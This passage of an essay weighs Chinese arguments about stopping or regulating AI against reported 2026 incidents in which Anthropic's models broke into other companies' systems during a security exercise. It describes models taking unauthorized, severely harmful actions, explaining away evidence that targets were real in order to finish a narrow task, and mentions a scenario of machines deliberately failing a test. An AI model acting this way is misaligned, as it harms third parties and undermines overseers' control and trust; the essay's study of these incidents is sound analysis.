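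The incidents fit Jiang's view because they did harm without a malicious user. Anthropic's follow-up work, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), supports it more strongly. Anthropic simulated a similar exercise with eight models and counted the runs in which each took at least one severely harmful action. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Sonnet 5 in 12%. The task and the testers' purpose were the same for all of them, so much of the difference must come from the models themselves. These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The models were also right whenever they concluded that the exercise was simulated.

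In the real incident, Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence otherwise. When Anthropic reran it from points in the record with clearer signs that the setting was real, it mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The open connection can't be the whole explanation either, because Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions in a separate test where the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

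Jiang's critics can reply that people made all the mistakes that led to the break-ins. Anthropic and Irregular failed to check the connection and didn't tell the models which systems to leave alone. Anthropic also ran the models without the safeguards it adds for customers. Earlier, it had trained one version of Mythos 5 partly on exercises that rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible, and another version without them. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. The company now regards leaving out the exercises as a mistake that probably made the model's behaviour worse.

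In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. By September it had concluded that the models were also misaligned, because they interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. It found no single root cause.

The critics are right that people were responsible, but Lin's version of the argument still fails. He separated the scientists who create a technology from the users who do harm with it. Anthropic both built and used the models, and its mistakes in both roles contributed to the incidents. Yuan could point out that the company chose the more usable version partly because it expected customers to prefer it, but a state laboratory might have made the same choice, since its staff would also want a usable model. The incidents also count against his claim that AI only carries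 out instructions, because nobody had told the models to explain away the evidence that their targets were real.

The findings don't fully support Jiang either. He imagined machines with bad intentions that hide their abilities, but Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to conceal anything. The fault also varied with training. When Anthropic gave a copy of the half-trained Mythos 5 more exercises in respecting limits, its average score for biased reasoning was about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the finished model. This suggests the problem came from how Anthropic trained a particular model and need not be present in every AI system.

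In *基于道德调节机制的人工智能责任伦理何以可能*, Luo Ao and Li Tao argue that AI is no longer just a tool. They propose building ethical principles into its design and sharing its governance among many parties. Their proposal would cover an incident like this one, in which a developer and a testing company both made mistakes. The danger of sharing responsibility is that each party can blame the others. Anthropic avoided this in July by saying it would approach the fixes as if it were solely responsible.

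## Whether AI can and should be stopped early

Even if the makers of AI share the blame for its harms, that does not mean anyone should stop its development. The scientists who debated Jiang in 2017 gave three reasons not to try: AI was still weak, other countries would build it anyway, and the law could set limits once they became necessary.

### The tiger that is still small

Wei Hui's slides had mentioned driverless-car accidents for which no court could convict anyone. Jiang asked what Wei could do about such dangers now that he had seen them. According to Wenhui Bao's transcript, Wei answered that researchers still understood the dangers only shallowly, so they would keep pushing the technology forward. Jiang asked whether Wei saw a problem with that, and Wei agreed there was one.

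Jiang then compared AI to a tiger. A Chinese idiom warns that raising a tiger invites trouble, but he said some people rely on luck and say the tiger is still small and far from eating anyone. He thought it more reasonable to consider the dangers before deciding whether to raise it. Wei replied that while risks are small or still controllable, researchers think more about the technical challenge and feasibility.

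Wei's two answers conflict. If researchers barely understand the dangers, they can't know that the risks are small, and if they are thinking mainly about feasibility, they may not notice when they start to lose control. A better defence would be that people learn to handle a technology by working with it while it is weak. That is a good reason to build and study small systems, but not to build much larger ones before the study is finished.

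The comparison also has a weakness, because everyone knows what a tiger cub grows into but people disagree about what AI will become. Jiang was asking people here to think about the dangers first, which is a weaker demand than his call to stop technologies at the source, since they may still decide to go ahead.

Wei had argued in his lecture that AI was weak. According to Wenhui Bao's record, he said that Alan Turing had expected a program to pass his test by 2000, and that researchers in the 1960s had expected robot secretaries and psychologists. They had also expected a computer to beat a chess master, which happened some 30 years late. Wei compared intelligence to an iceberg and said that AI had so far imitated only the tenth above the water.

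Wei's simplest example was a cage of chickens and rabbits with 10 heads and 30 legs. If c is the number of chickens and r the number of rabbits, then c + r = 10 and 2c + 4r = 30. A child can solve this without algebra. Ten chickens would have only 20 legs, and replacing a chicken with a rabbit adds two, so there must be five rabbits and five chickens. Wei said computers could easily solve the equations, but could only solve problems in a fixed form. A month earlier, a program from Chengdu had scored 105 out of 150 on the mathematics paper of the college entrance examination. He blamed its lost marks on questions set in words.

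This was too strong even in 2017. Daniel Bobrow's program STUDENT had solved algebra problems written in English in 1964, though it could handle only a narrow range of sentences. Wei was right that computers handled ordinary language badly, but that did not last. In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced that their AI systems had scored 100% at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026). Contestants must write proofs for six unfamiliar problems. Only seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* (2026).

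The missed predictions, from which Wei concluded that AI was extremely difficult, show only that experts are bad at predicting when AI will be able to do something. That applies equally to experts who predict that it will stay weak. AI's trouble with word problems, which Wei took for a basic defect, disappeared in less than a decade. Today's chatbots came out of deep learning, which trains networks of many layers on large amounts of data. Wei thought deep learning had little in common with the brain, and he expected more progress from imitating the brain closely.

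The Olympiad scores are much weaker evidence about danger. Being able to prove theorems doesn't give a system a reason to hurt anyone. How dangerous it is depends on what it tries to do and what people let it control, and Anthropic's break-ins are better evidence on that point. But the scores make it harder to argue that there is plenty of time, because that argument relies on a forecast like Wei's.

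### Fears from the cinema

Xu Yingjin, a philosopher at Fudan University, thinks many people fear AI because of the films they have watched. In *阐释的偏差*, which does not name Jiang, Xu (2022) argues that science-fiction films mislead the public in three ways. They show AI as robots in human form, partly because actors are cheaper than machines. They show it knowing everything and using that knowledge to oppress people. They also show it easily talking and sharing feelings with humans. Xu concludes that audiences come away with needless hope or panic, though he offers no survey of audiences.

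Xu's best example is *I, Robot*, in which a computer decides that some humans must die so that the rest can survive. He objects that fast calculation doesn't give a machine knowledge of the whole world, and that this one calculates badly because it counts people only as consumers of resources, when they also produce them. This is a good reason to doubt that a powerful machine would be wise, but a machine that acted on such a crude calculation could still do enormous harm.

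His third point soon became outdated. He wrote in August 2022 that existing technology could hardly produce software that talks as freely as the operating system in the film *Her*, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. ChatGPT's release did not disprove his further claim that a machine trained to recognise happy faces is never happy itself.

Some of this could apply to Jiang, who studies science fiction. His scenario of machines secretly agreeing to fail a test might have come from a film, though his worry about factory workers did not. Wei relied on films more openly, supporting his proposed limit on AI research with the plots of *I, Robot* and Steven Spielberg's *A.I.* Xu uses both as examples of how films mislead, but a fear that comes from a film can still be justified.

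### If China stopped and others did not

Lin Longnian's objection would apply even if AI were as dangerous as Jiang thought. He said that American and British scientists would keep speeding up their research if China stopped. He warned that a country whose science and technology stop developing can only end up "backward and beaten", as China was a century ago, or destroyed. "Backward and beaten" is a common phrase in China for the era of foreign invasions that began with the First Opium War.

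The history of China under its last emperors does not fit Jiang's proposal well, because the country was behind in many fields at once, from steamships to schools, and Jiang wanted to stop only some technologies. A country can give up a particular weapon and remain strong. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it to. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban and secretly went on making them, but never used them to defeat the United States. The Americans also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so this shows only that a strong country can sometimes safely stop first.

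Lin's argument also depends on which danger people fear. Chinese AI may protect them from a rival conquering China, but it adds to the danger that machines will destroy humanity. Lin himself had put the chance of that destruction at 50%. If this applied separately to each country's programme, humanity would have a one in two chance of surviving one programme and a one in four chance of surviving two. A government might still want its own programme if it thought defeat was almost as bad as extinction, but its people would share the extra risk.

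Jiang did not make this reply. He conceded the point and invoked "two bombs, one satellite" for military AI.

In practice, this concession greatly weakens his demand to stop. Every country can use the same excuse, and each new programme gives the others another reason to continue. Military AI is also harder to separate from civilian AI than nuclear weapons are from nuclear power. Bombs need a kind of uranium or plutonium that most power stations don't use, but a model that plans deliveries for a supermarket can plan them for an army. A government that wants strong military AI will probably want strong AI companies as well.

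Jiang could still ask countries to stop together. The nuclear programme he cited offers some precedent for building a technology while calling for its abolition. On the day of its first nuclear test in October 1964, the Chinese government promised never to use nuclear weapons first and proposed a world summit to ban them completely. But the summit never took place, and China's arsenal has grown quickly in recent years.

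### The talks in Geneva

The talks on autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets with little or no human control, are a test of whether rivals can agree to hold back. A week-long UN conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported. Governments did not commit to binding rules. About 100 countries had wanted such rules soon, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), but large arms producers including the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The conference worked under a convention on conventional weapons, ratified by 128 countries, whose members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

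The result mostly supports Lin. Some of the countries with the most to give up were the least willing to do so, and they have at least two more years to develop the weapons. Activists told ABC News that armed forces had already used drones that can strike on their own, though only in a few places.

Countries have stopped a weapon early before, under the same convention. In 1995 its members banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before armies had adopted them on a large scale. China and the United States had both been developing laser weapons that could damage eyes. But blinding lasers were easier for armies to give up than AI would be. The accord under discussion in Geneva would also cover only weapons, so even a strict version would leave most AI research untouched.

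Xu thinks people worry too much about these weapons. He argues that people would still choose where a drone flies and what it may attack, that it would mainly attack equipment such as tanks and radar, and that many other weapons also give strong countries an advantage. He can't imagine any organization wanting to develop a weapon completely outside human control. He is probably right about what armies want, but they could lose control without wanting to. Anthropic's models broke into other companies even though Anthropic didn't want them to, and an officer who approves a target area in the morning may not know who will be there when the drone fires.

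### Limits set by law

Wei proposed legislation to address the ethical worries and called the rules on cloning a good model for AI. He said that researchers who imitate the brain move from calculation to reasoning and then to memory, and that they may need to slow down or stop when they reach consciousness.

The history of cloning supports Jiang at least as much as Wei. Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, and many countries banned the cloning of human babies before anyone was known to have produced one, which is very close to stopping at the source. Early prohibition worked less well for human gene editing. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins in 2018, although China's official rules already forbade such work. China made implanting edited or cloned human embryos a specific crime only afterwards.

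Consciousness would be much harder to regulate than cloning. An inspector can find out whether a doctor has implanted a cloned embryo, but there is no agreed test for consciousness in a machine, so a laboratory that wanted to obey Wei's law wouldn't know when to stop. Wei himself told the audience that consciousness was one of four great unsolved problems of science, and that researchers might never explain it by breaking it down into parts.

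Jiang replied to Wei that AI might fail the Turing test on purpose. This misses the point slightly, because a machine might pass that test without being conscious. But any test based on what a machine says has a similar problem, since a chatbot that has learned from human writing can describe feelings whether or not it has any.

Wei's limit also doesn't cover the dangers he himself had listed. A company can monopolize AI, or a drone can get out of control, without any machine being conscious. Lin doubted that governments would respect the limit. He expected conscious robots to become a major field and countries to spend heavily on them, so legislation would face the same problem of competition.

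### Too early to know, too late to change

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a difficulty with controlling technology, now known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but can't foresee its effects. By the time they see the effects, the technology has become so widespread that changing it is slow and expensive.

Liang Zheng, deputy head of an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua University, believes that people can usually escape the dilemma by adjusting the rules as they go. He told Shen Qiusha (2023), for the Wenhui Bao article *新技术总会伴随新风险*, that cars had brakes before they were mass-marketed, and that engineers were still adding safety features such as airbags a century after the car's invention. He also thought that governments had reacted quickly to generative AI. China published draft rules on 11 April 2023, 132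 days after the release of ChatGPT. Liang summarized them as requiring reliable training data, disclosure that content was AI-generated, and liability for harm.

Cars are a less reassuring example than Liang suggests. Huge numbers of people died in crashes before airbags became common, and by then whole cities depended on driving. Engineers could also learn from each crash, but nobody could learn from a disaster that killed everyone. Liang admitted that AI was developing much faster than earlier technologies.

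The dilemma is a problem for Jiang too, because stopping a technology at the source means judging it when people know least about it. A committee that assessed the laser in 1960 would have had little idea of its later uses in eye surgery or in weapons meant to blind people. Jiang could answer that ignorance is a reason to wait if the harm might be irreversible. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can easily correct if they turn out badly. Under that advice, a factory could try robots in one workshop but should hesitate to dismiss the only people who can do the work without them.

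A pause is another way to gain time. Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the March 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to stop developing systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The laboratories did not pause. Zeng told Shen that large models could turn a potential risk into a real one within weeks. He doubted that six months would be enough to prepare but thought it better than nothing. The same article quoted Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, as calling the idea of stopping its development too naive.

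### The Chinese arguments of 2026

Wang Qian and Zhang Wei want AI to be limited earlier. They write that current rules mainly respond to harm that has already appeared, although AI can weaken people's natural abilities so gradually that nobody notices until it is too late to reverse. Their example is children who stare at screens and become short-sighted. They recommend assessing lines of AI development in advance to decide which may continue and which must halt. They consider it a warning sign when a product brings its maker obvious profits while its users gain little and must keep handing over personal information and promising not to hold anyone liable.

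Their proposal is close to Jiang's, but they reject his fear that AI might come to rule or destroy humans. They think such fears treat AI as a god, and that AI imitates only part of the brain's left hemisphere and can never in principle replace human creativity. This is another prediction that AI will stay weak, and the Olympiad results make it harder to believe. But their case for early limits doesn't depend on it, because children's eyesight can suffer even if AI is weak.

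Their best-known illustration is less persuasive. They imagine an intelligent knife that could replace Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient book *Zhuangzi* whose skill nourishes his own life, and object that it would be expensive to make, supply with cattle and repair. But if so, few people would buy it and nobody would need to stop it. A cheap knife that works better than the butcher would be a harder case.

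The legal scholar Sun Xiaoxia (2026) opposes early, strict and comprehensive regulation. In *中國人工智能立法*, he argues that "risk anxiety" should not dominate China's AI law. He thinks people imagine bias, unemployment, privacy leaks and superintelligence arriving together, although the combination is less likely than any one of them.

The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't help his case much. Suppose five independent risks each have a 20% chance of happening. The chance that all five happen is about 0.03%, but the chance that at least one does is about 67%. A government has reason to act on the 67% figure, because one serious harm is enough.

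Sun makes a better point when he says AI is not one thing. He splits the Chinese word for intelligence, *zhineng*, into *zhi*, the ability to understand and judge, and *neng*, the ability to do things. He believes the greatest danger comes from systems that can do a lot but judge badly. The rules should therefore depend on how far both abilities have developed and what people use the system for. Factories and media companies could put efficiency first, within limits that protect workers, copyright and truth. In medicine, driving and military work, a system would have to meet the standard for both.

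This exposes another weakness in the tiger comparison, since speech transcription and autonomous weapons are very different technologies. It also shows that Sun accepts some early limits. A weapon that can hit its target but can't reliably recognise a civilian would fail his standard before an army used it.

Sun's approach depends on measuring judgement, which he admits the law can do only indirectly, by observing what a system does. He suggests looking at how well it reasons, explains itself, applies what it has learned elsewhere and corrects its own mistakes. Anthropic's models had the combination he fears, because they were very good at breaking into computers but poor at judging whether the computers were real. Anthropic discovered how serious this was only after the models had broken into real ones.
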